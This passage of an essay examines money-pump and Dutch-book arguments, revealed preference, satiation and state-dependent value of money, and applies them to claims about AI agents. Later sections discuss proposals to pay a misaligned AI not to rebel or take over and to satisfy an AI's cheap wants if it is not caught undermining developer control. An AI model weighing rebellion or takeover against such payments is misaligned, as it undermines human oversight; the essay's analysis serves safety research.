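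Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use purchase records to test for maximization, recover a shopper's preferences and forecast its demand without assuming a particular utility formula. The second condition on the list is his version of Afriat's test, now called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. The test still needs to assume non-satiation, because otherwise a constant utility function would fit any purchase record.

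By the fourth condition, an observer who assumes only local non-satiation will find that whenever a record passes, some strictly increasing utility function fits it. This is not evidence that the shopper wants more of everything, because no record of purchases could distinguish a shopper who always wants more of every good from one who is merely locally non-satiated. A constant utility function fits every record, whether it passes or fails.

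### Deciding in advance what counts as more

Afriat's theorem concerns quantities of goods at given prices, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between toppings. *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) extends it to choices of any kind. The paper starts with a set of options and an ordering of some of them, fixed before anyone looks at the choices. For groceries, the ordering ranks one bundle above another if the first contains at least as much of every good and more of at least one. For gambles over sums of money, it can rank one gamble above another if the first gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum and a better chance of reaching at least one.

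The observer then looks for a preference that fits the choices and agrees with the ordering. Nishimura and colleagues prove that such a preference exists exactly when the choices satisfy a generalized version of the condition on cycles. They also note that without the ordering, the observer can always find a preference that fits, because total indifference is consistent with any choices.

The pizza trades fail the test if the ordering puts each slice with ten pennies above the same slice with nine, and pass if it puts nine pennies above ten. The theorem holds for both orderings, so the observer can't use it to choose between them. Nishimura and colleagues interpret the ordering as an objective ranking that every individual shares. This is close to the strongest assumption in the previous section, that one good will serve for all agents.

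Another way to exclude total indifference is strict rationalization, which requires every option the agent passed over to be worse than the one it took. Nishimura and colleagues also discuss this requirement, and think it appropriate when there is good reason to believe it holds. Under it, the fruit shopper is inconsistent even without the assumption that more is better, because the shopper could have afforded either bundle in either week and chose a different one each time. The diner's choices still meet the requirement, because the ranking from 0 to 3 makes every accepted trade a strict improvement.

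The observer also needs a reason to think that the fruit shopper wasn't indifferent. The observer can add a penny to the bundle the shopper passed over and see whether the shopper switches, but this test works only if the shopper wants the penny. A shopper who doesn't want it may keep the original choice even if indifferent, so the test relies on the resource premise again.

### Pumps, arbitrage and possible agents

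Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, apply this kind of test to money pumps. Their trader knows what the shopper will buy on each occasion, sells it exactly that, and acquires the same bundles in whatever order is cheapest. If σ(*t*) is the occasion whose bundle the trader acquires on occasion *t*, the trader's profit is

Σ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₜ − *x*_σ(*t*))

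A record allows a money pump if some order makes this sum positive. For the fruit shopper, swapping the two bundles makes the sum $2 + $2 = $4. Lanier and colleagues report that a record allows no pump exactly when there is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function U such that every purchase maximizes U(*x*) − *p*ₜ · *x*.

In that expression, each dollar spent always lowers the shopper's utility by one unit. Afriat's test requires only that an extra dollar be worth something, and its worth can differ between occasions. The pump test is therefore stricter. Suppose a shopper buys one apple when apples cost $1, and two the next week, when they cost $2 each. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because two apples in the first week would have cost more than the shopper spent that week. Yet a trader could have bought two apples in the first week and one in the second, for a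 total of $4, and sold them to the shopper for $5. The shopper may just have been short of cash until payday. The purchases still fail the pump test, because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both weeks.

Lanier and colleagues also prove that the most a trader can extract equals the least utility, measured in money, that the shopper can have wasted under any such function U. For the fruit shopper, this is $4. Saying that the shopper is indifferent to fruit no longer excuses its purchases. If it valued dollars but not fruit, it should have bought nothing, so it wasted all $8. We could excuse it only by saying that it is indifferent to dollars, which the expression doesn't allow.

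They suggest that a shopper who wastes money this way may instead value money but respond to the wrong prices, perhaps because its price list is out of date. If the fruit shopper had mixed up the two weeks' prices, it would have thought it was buying the cheaper fruit each time. An observer who sees only the purchases can't tell this shopper from one who doesn't care what anything costs.

A standard result about financial markets has the same form. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, cannot lose money and makes money in at least one state. If the $1 tickets on heads and tails from the earlier Dutch book are priced at 60 cents and 70 cents, anyone can sell a pair and keep 30 cents. An agent that wants more money in every state would go on selling pairs without limit. If the prices are 40 cents and 60 cents, a pair sells for exactly what it will pay out. An agent that thinks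 heads is 40% likely, and values every dollar equally, would be content not to trade at these prices.

In general, for a market with finitely many assets and states, prices allow no arbitrage exactly when some agent with strictly increasing preferences could find a best trade at those prices. The proof constructs such an agent from the prices themselves, just as I can read the 40% belief in heads off the 40-cent ticket, so nobody in the market has to resemble that agent. There would also be no arbitrage if people with no interest in money picked two positive ticket prices out of a hat, subject to a rule that they add up to $1.

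### The triviality objection

Critics of the argument about AI have raised the same problem. Bales discusses a further premise, Informativeness, which says that knowing an AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects the premise as it stands because any behaviour fits that description. We can always attribute to an agent a utility function that gives positive utility to each action it takes and zero to everything else. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also crediting it to Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, and add that the description fits even an "agent" that does nothing.

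Bales gives a harder example than the indifferent diner. An agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Perhaps it prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. This agent can want pennies as much as anyone. If having the banana and then the carrot was worth more than three pennies to it, it gained from the trades.

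The resource premise doesn't exclude this reading, because it compares outcomes that differ only in money, and here the agent held different fruit along the way. To exclude it, the observer must also assume that only the final holdings matter. The premise also doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs, so a diner who wants pennies might pay for every swap, expecting the seller to refund the money tenfold. Bales notes that limits on an agent's utilities are uninformative if its probabilities can be anything, so an informative model has to constrain both.

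Defenders of exploitation arguments have a good reply to the charge of triviality. They are asking whether a utility function over particular things, such as toppings, fits the agent's behaviour when money is the measure, not whether any utility function at all fits it. Suppose someone spends $3 going from anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom and back to anchovy. Then either this person has no utility function over toppings, or more money isn't always better for them when the topping is the same. They may still be maximizing something else, such as a function of their whole history of toppings, but the test has ruled out a specific hypothesis about them.

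This answers the claim that the theorems have no content, and it shows that their content comes from the resource premise. The trades establish only that the agent's preferences among toppings are faulty, that it has no use for dollars, or both. An observer needs the premise to conclude that the preferences are faulty. If the agent is an unfamiliar machine, the same trades could just as easily mean that it has no use for dollars.

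The fact that nobody manages to money-pump an agent does not show whether it wants money. A rock, for example, never accepts a losing trade. We can describe it as indifferent between all options, in which case its preferences are complete and transitive and it maximizes a constant utility function. We can also describe it as having no preferences, and its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. Defenders reply that the systems worth worrying about are those that change the world around them, and that these will generally need resources to do so. That may be true, but the money-pump argument does not show it, so the claim needs separate support.

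Bales draws a similar conclusion about utility functions in general. We can make the argument about AI informative by constraining the functions we attribute to a system, but the constraints have to be plausible. He suggests that we might find plausible constraints by studying current AI techniques, if future systems descend from those techniques, or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. He considers the need for such constraints a serious drawback, because part of the argument's appeal was that it seemed to predict AI behaviour from very few assumptions.

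The resource premise is a constraint of this kind. An observer has to adopt it before a pump can count as evidence of inconsistency, so the pump cannot also be evidence for the premise. Suppose one observer assumes the diner wants pennies and another assumes it wants to get rid of them. After watching the same three trades, the first will call the diner inconsistent and the second will see nothing wrong. Repeating the trades will not settle their disagreement.

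## Agents that have enough

An agent can want pennies and still reach a point where it has no use for more. Economists describe fading interest in a good as diminishing marginal value, bounded value, or satiation. These are easy to confuse, but only satiation violates the premise that an agent always values more of the resource.

### Three ways of wanting less

Let *m* be the number of pennies an agent holds. If it values them at √*m*, each penny adds less than the one before, but the total grows without limit. If it values them at 1 − exp(−*m*), the total keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it. If it values them at min(*m*, 100), each of the first 100 pennies adds one unit of value and later pennies add nothing.

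| Value of *m* pennies | Upper limit | Gain from 100 to 101 pennies | Does the resource premise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*m* | None | About 0.05 | Always |
| 1 − exp(−*m*) | 1 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | Always |
| min(*m*, 100) | 100 | 0 | Only up to 100 pennies |

The agent acts on a gain as small as 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ whenever nothing else is at stake. Offered the same slice of pizza with 100 pennies or with 101, it takes the 101. The size of the gain matters when the agent weighs pennies against something else. Suppose it adds the value of its pennies to the value of its topping. With ten pennies, it will pay one for any topping it values over its current one by more than 0.00008. Wealth therefore makes this agent easier to money-pump, and it still ends each cycle worse off by its own standards.

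In a real machine, whether bounded value leads to satiation can depend on how a programmer writes the formula. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − exp(−*m*) to exactly 1 once holdings *m* reach about 38, so a program that compared options using this formula would be satiated from there on. The formula −exp(−*m*) ranks holdings identically in exact arithmetic, but a program using it could still distinguish larger holdings from smaller ones until *m* reached about 745.

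### Fifty pennies to spare

An agent might value pennies at min(*m*, 100) and have cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings. If it starts with 150 pennies and pays one for each trade around the cycle, then after sixteen rounds it has its original topping and 102 pennies, which it values exactly as much as the 150. Two more trades bring it down to 100, so it has given up 50 pennies that were worth nothing to it. It becomes worse off than if it had refused every trade only when it completes the seventeenth round, with 99 pennies.

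An observer learns little from the first fifty payments, because an agent that was indifferent among the toppings might have made them too. The two agents behave differently only when they are down to 100 pennies, at which point the indifferent one stops paying and the one with cyclic preferences continues.

A trader who knows about the surplus can charge 51 pennies at once. Paying would leave the agent with 99 pennies and one less unit of value, so it will accept if it prefers the new topping by more than one unit. Gustafsson's argument requires only a soured option, and the same topping less 51 pennies is one, although the same topping less one penny is not. Satiation in pennies therefore doesn't defeat his case that cyclic preferences are irrational.

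Satiation is a bigger problem for the prediction that capable machines will remove their inconsistencies, because few of the losses a machine incurs will be large enough to use up a big surplus. An agent that has a million pennies and a satiation point of 100 loses nothing it cares about until someone charges it more than 999,900 pennies for a topping.

### Extra resources as insurance

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give the main reply, which is that even an agent with a limited goal can rarely be certain of achieving it, so extra resources can raise its chance of success or insure it against loss. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) cites both for the more general claim that more resources help with almost any goal.

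Imagine an agent whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse above freezing until spring. Once the heater works and the fuel tank is full, it might seem to need no more money. But more money would buy a second heater, then a generator in case the power fails, then someone to watch the generator. Suppose that with *m* coins its chance of success is

P(*m*) = 1 − exp(−*m*/*k*)

where *k* measures how quickly money helps: every additional *k* coins cut the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, one more coin is worth roughly (1/*k*) × exp(−*m*/*k*). That is positive for every *m*, so the reply works. The goal is limited, and the agent still prefers more coins to fewer.

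However, the value of a coin soon becomes very small. At *m* = 10*k* it is about 0.000045/*k*, and no amount of extra money could raise the chance of success by more than about 0.000045. With *k* at 100, an agent with 1,000 coins that loses one adds less than one in two million to its chance of failure. If watching for bad trades distracts it from the thermostat and adds one in a million, it does better to let the coin go.

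Such an agent may let many coins go. Suppose guarding each coin lowers its chance of success by 0.001/*k*. Coins then become worth guarding only when the agent is down to about 6.9*k*, so an agent that starts with 10*k* will ignore its losses until it has lost nearly a third of its money. By then its chance of failure has risen from 0.000045 to 0.001. Guarding all of those coins would have lowered its chance of success by about 0.003, so it was right to ignore the losses.

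This depends on the cost being something other than coins. Because the agent always prefers more coins, it should spend one whenever that saves two. It should also refuse any losing trade that it can recognize and refuse for free. But recognizing a cycle takes at least a little computation, so Arbital's exception for inconsistencies that aren't worth fixing covers this agent too, even though it values every coin it loses.

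The reply also assumes that the agent wants the highest possible chance of success. An agent that regards a 99% chance as good enough has a true satiation point at about 4.6*k* coins. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research project on agents of roughly this kind, which try to meet set constraints, called aspirations, instead of maximizing anything.

### Enough of one good, or of all goods

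An agent may have all the pennies it wants and still want more of something else. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example that people want only so much oxygen but would go on improving the world for a long time if they kept seeing easy ways to do it. An agent with even one insatiable want is insatiable overall, and the page argues that an AI with many different wants would be insatiable for this reason.

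If so, a trader can sometimes charge something other than pennies. Suppose the agent with 150 pennies also has 9 apples, which it values at the square root of their number. Losing a penny doesn't lower its utility, but losing an apple lowers it by 3 − √8, or about 0.17. The trader can run the same pump and charge apples.

Now suppose a shop sells apples for a penny each. The agent would spend its 50 spare pennies on 50 apples and have no surplus left for a trader to take without harming it. So an agent can be satiated in money only if it is satiated in everything money can buy. This is a good reason to use money in these arguments, since satiation in oxygen or pizza is much more common.

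Another good can take the place of money only if the agent wants more of it than it already has and trades can take it away. An agent may want a better world, but it is hard to take that from the agent a little at a time. An AI might want to prove ever more theorems and yet have no use for more electricity, because its processors are already running at full speed. So even if every agent is insatiable, it doesn't follow that one good will serve for all of them.

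### Markets with satiated traders

Economists who study whole markets usually assume local non-satiation because it ensures that everyone spends their whole budget. Without it, there may be no Walrasian equilibrium, which is a set of prices at which everyone buys their favourite affordable bundle, supply covers demand, and any goods left over are free.

The problem arises even with two people and one good. Ann has 3 loaves of bread and wants only 2, while Bob has 1 loaf and always wants more. At any positive price, Bob can afford only one loaf in total, because his own loaf is all he has to sell, so Ann's third loaf goes unsold even though he wants it. At a price of zero, he wants an unlimited number of loaves, so there is no price at which supply equals demand.

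One solution is to let some people spend more than their goods are worth. If Bob gets an allowance equal to the price of one loaf, he buys 2 loaves, Ann keeps 2, and the market clears. Economists call this a dividend equilibrium, or an equilibrium with slack. According to *Indivisible goods and fiat money*, Kajii showed in 1996 that it amounts to an ordinary equilibrium with paper money added as a commodity that nobody wants for its own sake. In the example, Bob pays for the third loaf with a token, and Ann accepts it because she has no use for the loaf either.

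Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, gives two settings in which satiation arises naturally. In one, prices are fixed and people trade ration coupons. In the other, people receive chances of getting indivisible objects, such as rooms in a shared house. Someone certain to get their favourite room can't do better with a larger budget. Later work treats satiation as normal whenever the set of possible choices is limited. *Equilibrium theory with satiable and non ordered* points out that Mas-Colell's equilibrium with slack is a weak notion, and that he gives no conditions for an ordinary Walrasian equilibrium to exist.

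Economists can also keep the ordinary theory by assuming that people would be satiated only by quantities larger than they could ever obtain. A defender of the money pump could make the same assumption about an AI. If the AI never gets near its satiation point, the resource premise holds throughout the range that matters. But this depends on how much the AI has compared with how much it wants, which the trades alone can't establish.

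### Money and happiness

Psychologists have looked for a satiation point by asking people with different incomes how happy they are. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no plateau. He used 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults about their feelings during daily life. Well-being rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

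The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together with Barbara Mellers. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at the 15th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 85th percentiles of happiness within each income bracket, and estimated separate slopes below and above $100,000. Happiness stopped rising above $100,000 only among the least happy 20%. In the middle of the range, happiness kept rising steadily with log income, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. The 2010 study had used a measure that couldn't distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy.

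The location of the plateau is less certain than this suggests. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the 2023 paper took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. The 2023 paper also fitted separate lines below and above the threshold, so the two need not meet there. Among the unhappiest 15%, the fitted lines show a jump in happiness at $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money stops helping them at that point.

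Research on richer people has found no general plateau in happiness. Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found the wealthy substantially happier. He published the study himself, without peer review (Xataka On, *To No One’s Surprise*). *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, surveyed two samples totalling more than 4,000 millionaires. Wealthier millionaires were modestly happier, but only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other.

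The evidence suggests that money has diminishing marginal value for most people. If happiness follows the logarithm of income, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much happiness as going from $200,000 to $400,000, and more income always adds some. But these studies compare different people, so they don't show how much an extra dollar would affect any one person. They also measure happiness, whereas the resource premise is about preference. An unhappy person earning $150,000 might be no happier with more money but still want it for their children, and would object to paying $60 to a corrupt dean.

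### AI systems that want more, but not much more

Recent proposals would give AI systems limited wants on purpose. Carl Shulman made an early suggestion of this kind in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, which built on Omohundro's work. Thornley and MacAskill develop the idea in detail. They want developers to train AIs to value wealth of *w* dollars at approximately

*u*(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*)

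so that people could afford to pay a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, not to rebel. Suppose that such an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. Since its utility can't exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it. A 51% chance of receiving $394 is worth just over 0.5, so it would prefer the payment.

These AIs place bounded value on resources but are never satiated. Thornley and MacAskill say that the AIs would still prefer more resources to fewer, other things being equal, so the resource premise holds for them. They also argue that the AIs would be immune to the usual money pumps, because their preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley and MacAskill grant that it might be better to build AIs that don't care about resources at all, but they think this would be hard, partly because many training tasks reward acquiring resources.

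A capped function such as min(*w*, 394) would also make small payments attractive, but the AI would be neutral about risk below the cap and have no reason to work for further wages above it. With the function they propose, the AI accepts and refuses the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million. They add that a low marginal utility needn't make the AI work less hard for a dollar, since utilities of this kind describe only its choices between gambles.

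Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this disposition into four open-weight language models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, which included the statement that money and computing power "have steeply diminishing marginal utility for me". They then used a copy of each model with the description in its prompt as the teacher for a student copy without it. The Gemma students roughly matched their teachers on the standard test, while the Qwen students improved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the standard format. The direct methods did as well or better on the Gemma models.

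These tests can't always distinguish bounded value from satiation. In one question, the model has $70,000 and can choose an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, it loses everything. The intended answer is the smaller prize. But an agent with no use for more than $98,000 would give the same answer, because that gamble is more likely to give it all it wants. A simpler test of the resource premise would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed $98,000 and a guaranteed $99,000.

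Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, acknowledge the same problem in measuring models that nobody has trained to be risk-averse. Someone who takes a small guaranteed sum over a chance of a large one may dislike risk or have no use for the large sum. In one experiment, the researchers offered OpenAI models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 guaranteed tokens. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Newer models generally seemed to treat the number of units as the value, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The experiment gives no sign that GPT-5.6 is satiated below 20 tokens, but it can't show how the model would choose with a million at stake.

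*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a March 2026 Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen, comes closest to relying on satiation. Mallen proposes that when an AI has unintended wants that are cheap to satisfy, such as a high score for each task, developers satisfy them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. They would look for a cheap reward that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most. If rebelling could gain the AI only that same outcome, it would have reason to rebel only if it thought its chance of success was greater than 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep their promise of the reward.

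Mallen suggests adding a small bonus for good work. The bonus motivates the AI only if it still wants more of something, so the reward leaves it slightly short of satiation. He also assumes that the AI's wants concern each task separately, so that developers can measure and satisfy them one task at a time. His main worry is that the AI may have ambitious wants as well. If 90% of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part to guide nearly everything it does.

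Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. In one of two attempts, it refused both options. In the other, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task, and said it did so because giving to charity seemed the right thing to do.

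## When money is worth more in some states than in others

How much an agent values another dollar can depend on what happens, as well as on how much it already has. A farmer thinks there is a 10% chance of drought next summer. In a drought she would need cash for cattle feed, so an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her as in a normal year. She will pay up to about 18 cents for an insurance policy that pays $1 in a drought, although she expects it to pay out only 10 cents on average. Her neighbour thinks a drought is three times as likely, but he is saving for a boat to sail on the local reservoir, so a dollar would be worth only half as much to him in a drought as in a normal year. He will also pay up to about 18 cents for the policy.

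Money has state-dependent value for both of them, meaning that the same sum is worth more in some states than in others. Both always want another dollar, so the resource premise holds for them. But an insurer who sees only what each will pay cannot tell which of them thinks a drought is more likely.

To find the neighbour's highest price, count a dollar in a normal year as one unit of value. If the policy costs *q* dollars, he gains 1 − *q* dollars in a drought and loses *q* otherwise. The gain is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − *q*) to him and the loss costs him 0.7 × *q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. The farmer's limit is 0.2/1.1, which also rounds to 0.18. In general, if Cr(*s*) is an agent's degree of belief in a state and *m*(*s*) is the value to it of an extra dollar in that state, the most it will pay for a $1 ticket on *s* is

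price(*s*) = Cr(*s*) × *m*(*s*) / Σ Cr(*t*) × *m*(*t*)

where the sum runs over all the states *t*. Belief and value enter this formula only as a product. If we replace the agent's beliefs with any others that give positive probability to the same states, we can adjust the values of money to keep every product the same, and the agent will then accept and refuse exactly the same bets. A third person who thought a drought 17.6% likely, and valued every dollar equally, would bet just as the neighbour does.

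In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed axioms that let him derive an agent's beliefs from its choices, but they do not remove this ambiguity. They require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state, which excludes someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain but the ice cream in the sun. If a drought would halve the value of everything the neighbour might win, he still prefers $2 to $1 in any weather, so he satisfies the axioms. Savage's method would then assign him a belief of 17.6%, because it treats each prize as equally valuable in every state.

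### Dollars and yen

Even the choice of currency can change the beliefs that an observer infers. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an agent that is unsure whether a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow. The agent is indifferent among three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different one of these states. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state will infer that it gives each state a probability of 1/3.

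Now suppose the tickets pay one yen. A yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in one state, 1/125 in another and 1/150 in the last, so the agent values the yen tickets in the ratio 15 : 12 : 10. An observer who assumes a yen is worth the same to the agent in every state will divide each number by their sum, 37.

| Yen to the dollar | Price of a $1 ticket, in dollars | Price of a 1-yen ticket, in yen |
|---|---|---|
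| 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

Each column of prices adds up to 1, apart from rounding, so both sets of odds are coherent. They also describe the same preferences. A bet that wins $2 in the 100-yen state and loses $1 in each of the others is exactly fair at the dollar odds. In yen, the bet wins 200 in that state and loses 125 or 150 in the others. It is also fair at the yen odds, because 15 × 200 = 12 × 125 + 10 × 150.

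If the agent quoted 1/3 for each state in both currencies, which might seem more consistent, a bookmaker could exploit it by offering two bets. In the yen bet, the agent loses 900 yen in the 100-yen state and wins 900 yen in the 150-yen state. In the dollar bet, it wins $8 in the 100-yen state, loses $1 in the 125-yen state and loses $7 in the 150-yen state. Both bets are fair at odds of 1/3, but together they lose the agent $1 in every state. At 100 yen to the dollar, it loses $9 worth of yen and wins $8. At 125, it loses $1 on the dollar bet and nothing on the yen bet. At 150, it wins $6 worth of yen and loses $7.

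Schervish and his colleagues concluded that choices determine a unique set of beliefs only once we have decided what counts as a constant outcome. Dollars are the natural choice if the agent buys everything in American shops whose prices do not change with the exchange rate, and yen are the natural choice if it does all its shopping in Tokyo. But we cannot tell from its bets where it shops, and if it shops in both places, the value it places on each currency may vary from state to state.

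### Losing in every state and losing in some

Since odds need not match beliefs, a Dutch book does not by itself show that an agent's beliefs violate the laws of probability. It can still show that the agent has lost something it wanted. Suppose a set of bets loses the agent *L*(*s*) dollars in each state *s*, and that the sums are small enough for *m*(*s*) to stay constant. The expected loss, in units of value, is

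Σ Cr(*s*) × *m*(*s*) × *L*(*s*)

If the agent never wants less money, no term in this sum is negative. If it also wants more money in at least one state it thinks possible, at least one term is positive. Losing money in every state therefore makes the agent worse off overall, however much the value of money varies between states. These conditions are weaker than strict monotonicity, which requires the agent to want more money in every state.

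The converse fails, because an agent with incoherent beliefs can still bet at coherent odds. Suppose the agent that was 60% confident of heads and 70% confident of tails weighs what it would gain on heads against what it would lose on tails. It will pay at most 0.6/1.3 of a dollar, or 46 cents, for the ticket on heads, and 54 cents for the ticket on tails. These prices add up to $1, so a bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets makes no profit, although the agent's beliefs still add up to 130%.

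If money has negative value to an agent in even one state, a guaranteed loss of money can benefit the agent. Suppose an agent will walk home if a fair coin lands heads and go shopping if it lands tails. Each $1 coin in its pocket is a burden on the walk, worth minus half a unit of value, but is worth one unit in the shops. The agent pays $1.50 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. On heads it has $1.50 less to carry, a gain of 0.75 units, and on tails it is 50 cents poorer, a loss of 0.5 units. On average it gains 0.125 units, even though the ticket costs more than it could ever pay out. But if the agent can throw coins away freely, a coin is never worth less than nothing to it, and the trade no longer benefits it.

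In other cases money is merely useless in one state. The agent can then give away tickets that pay out only in that state, and lose nothing it cares about. Nau, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, calls prices coherent if they do not expose the agent to a sure loss, and ex post coherent in a state if they do not expose it to a loss there without any possible gain elsewhere. An agent that gives away these tickets can be coherent without being ex post coherent in the state where they pay out. Nau's theorem is that prices are coherent exactly when some probability distribution fits them, and ex post coherent in a state exactly when some fitting distribution gives that state a positive probability. Read as beliefs, this agent's prices imply that it thinks the state impossible, though it may think the state quite likely.

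The timing of a trader's charges therefore matters. In the pump built on Allais's choices, the person pays one penny before the coin toss and another if they win it. Suppose a penny would mean nothing to them once they were sure of $1 million. They would still regret the penny they paid before the toss if they lost it and won nothing. If the trader charged only after a favourable toss, he would collect pennies only when the person no longer cared about them.

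### Bets on the end of the world

Nobody can spend money or collect a debt after the world has ended. So someone who thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending this decade should pay nothing for a ticket that pays $1 million if it does, and loses nothing by giving such tickets away. They would set a price of zero for a ticket that pays $1 if the world ends and, ignoring interest, $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it survives. Someone who thinks the world cannot end this decade would set the same prices.

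The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem by having one side pay in advance. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Yudkowsky can therefore use the $100 even if he is right, and Caplan, if he wins, is repaid in a world where he can spend the money.

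This makes a bet possible, but it does not isolate Yudkowsky's belief from the value he places on money. Let *P* be his probability that the world will end in the way the bet describes, and let *k* be the value to him of a 2030 dollar, if the world survives, relative to a 2017 dollar. Judged on money alone, the bet is worth taking if 100 is at least (1 − *P*) × *k* × 200, so his choice again limits only the product of (1 − *P*) and *k*. If *k* is 1, he must think the end at least 50% likely. If a 2017 dollar was worth one and a half times as much to him as a 2030 dollar, 25% is enough, and if it was worth twice as much, the bet is worth taking even if *P* is 0.

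Loans make the odds even harder to interpret. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 for 13 years at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would not have had to repay either debt after the end of the world. The loan would have been the better deal whatever he believed about AI. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan likewise regards the bet mainly as a wager that interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 would double by 2030 anyway. He would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect whatever the cause.

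Yudkowsky also had a motive besides money. The terms of the bet required Caplan, who had a perfect public betting record at the time, to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets to that end. The remark is at least partly a joke, but people may accept poor odds for publicity or for fun. An observer who infers beliefs from the odds has to assume that no such motive played a part.

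Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a similar bet with Greg Colbourn. He paid Colbourn $250 in advance in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Since the money would double in less than four years, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at more than 18.9% a year above inflation. Few people with good credit need to pay that much, so his acceptance is somewhat better evidence that he expects the world to end or that he had another motive, such as publicity.

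Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to any pessimist who would enjoy spending more now. But a pessimist who thinks the end of the world is 50% likely still has an even chance of having to repay the debt, and may not want much that money can buy in the meantime. We therefore can't tell from their reluctance to borrow alone whether they doubt that the world will end or place little value on extra spending.

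### Illness and the value of a dollar

Illness changes the value of money less drastically, and economists have tried to measure by how much. The answer affects how much insurance people should buy. If money is less useful to people when they are ill, they should insure less of their income against illness, and if it is more useful, they should insure more. De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, write a person's utility as

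*U*(*C*, *S*) = (1 + φ₁*S*) × ln(*C*) − φ₀*S*

where *C* is the person's consumption, and *S* is 1 if the person is ill and 0 if not. φ₀ is the direct harm of being ill. φ₁ is the change in the value of consumption, so a φ₁ of −0.5 means that illness halves the value of any extra spending. Only φ₁ affects how the person bets. Someone can dread an illness and still see little point in having more money if it comes.

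Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, estimated how the value of extra consumption changes with health. They used the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey that follows elderly and near-elderly people over time, and measured long-run income in place of consumption and reported well-being in place of utility. They found that well-being fell further among richer people when they developed a chronic disease, as it should if money is worth less in poor health, because richer people then lose some of the benefit of their extra income. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases went with a fall of 10% to 25% in the value of extra consumption, compared with its value to someone with no chronic disease. An earlier working paper by Finkelstein and colleagues had a central estimate of 11%, with a 95% confidence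 interval from 2% to 17%.

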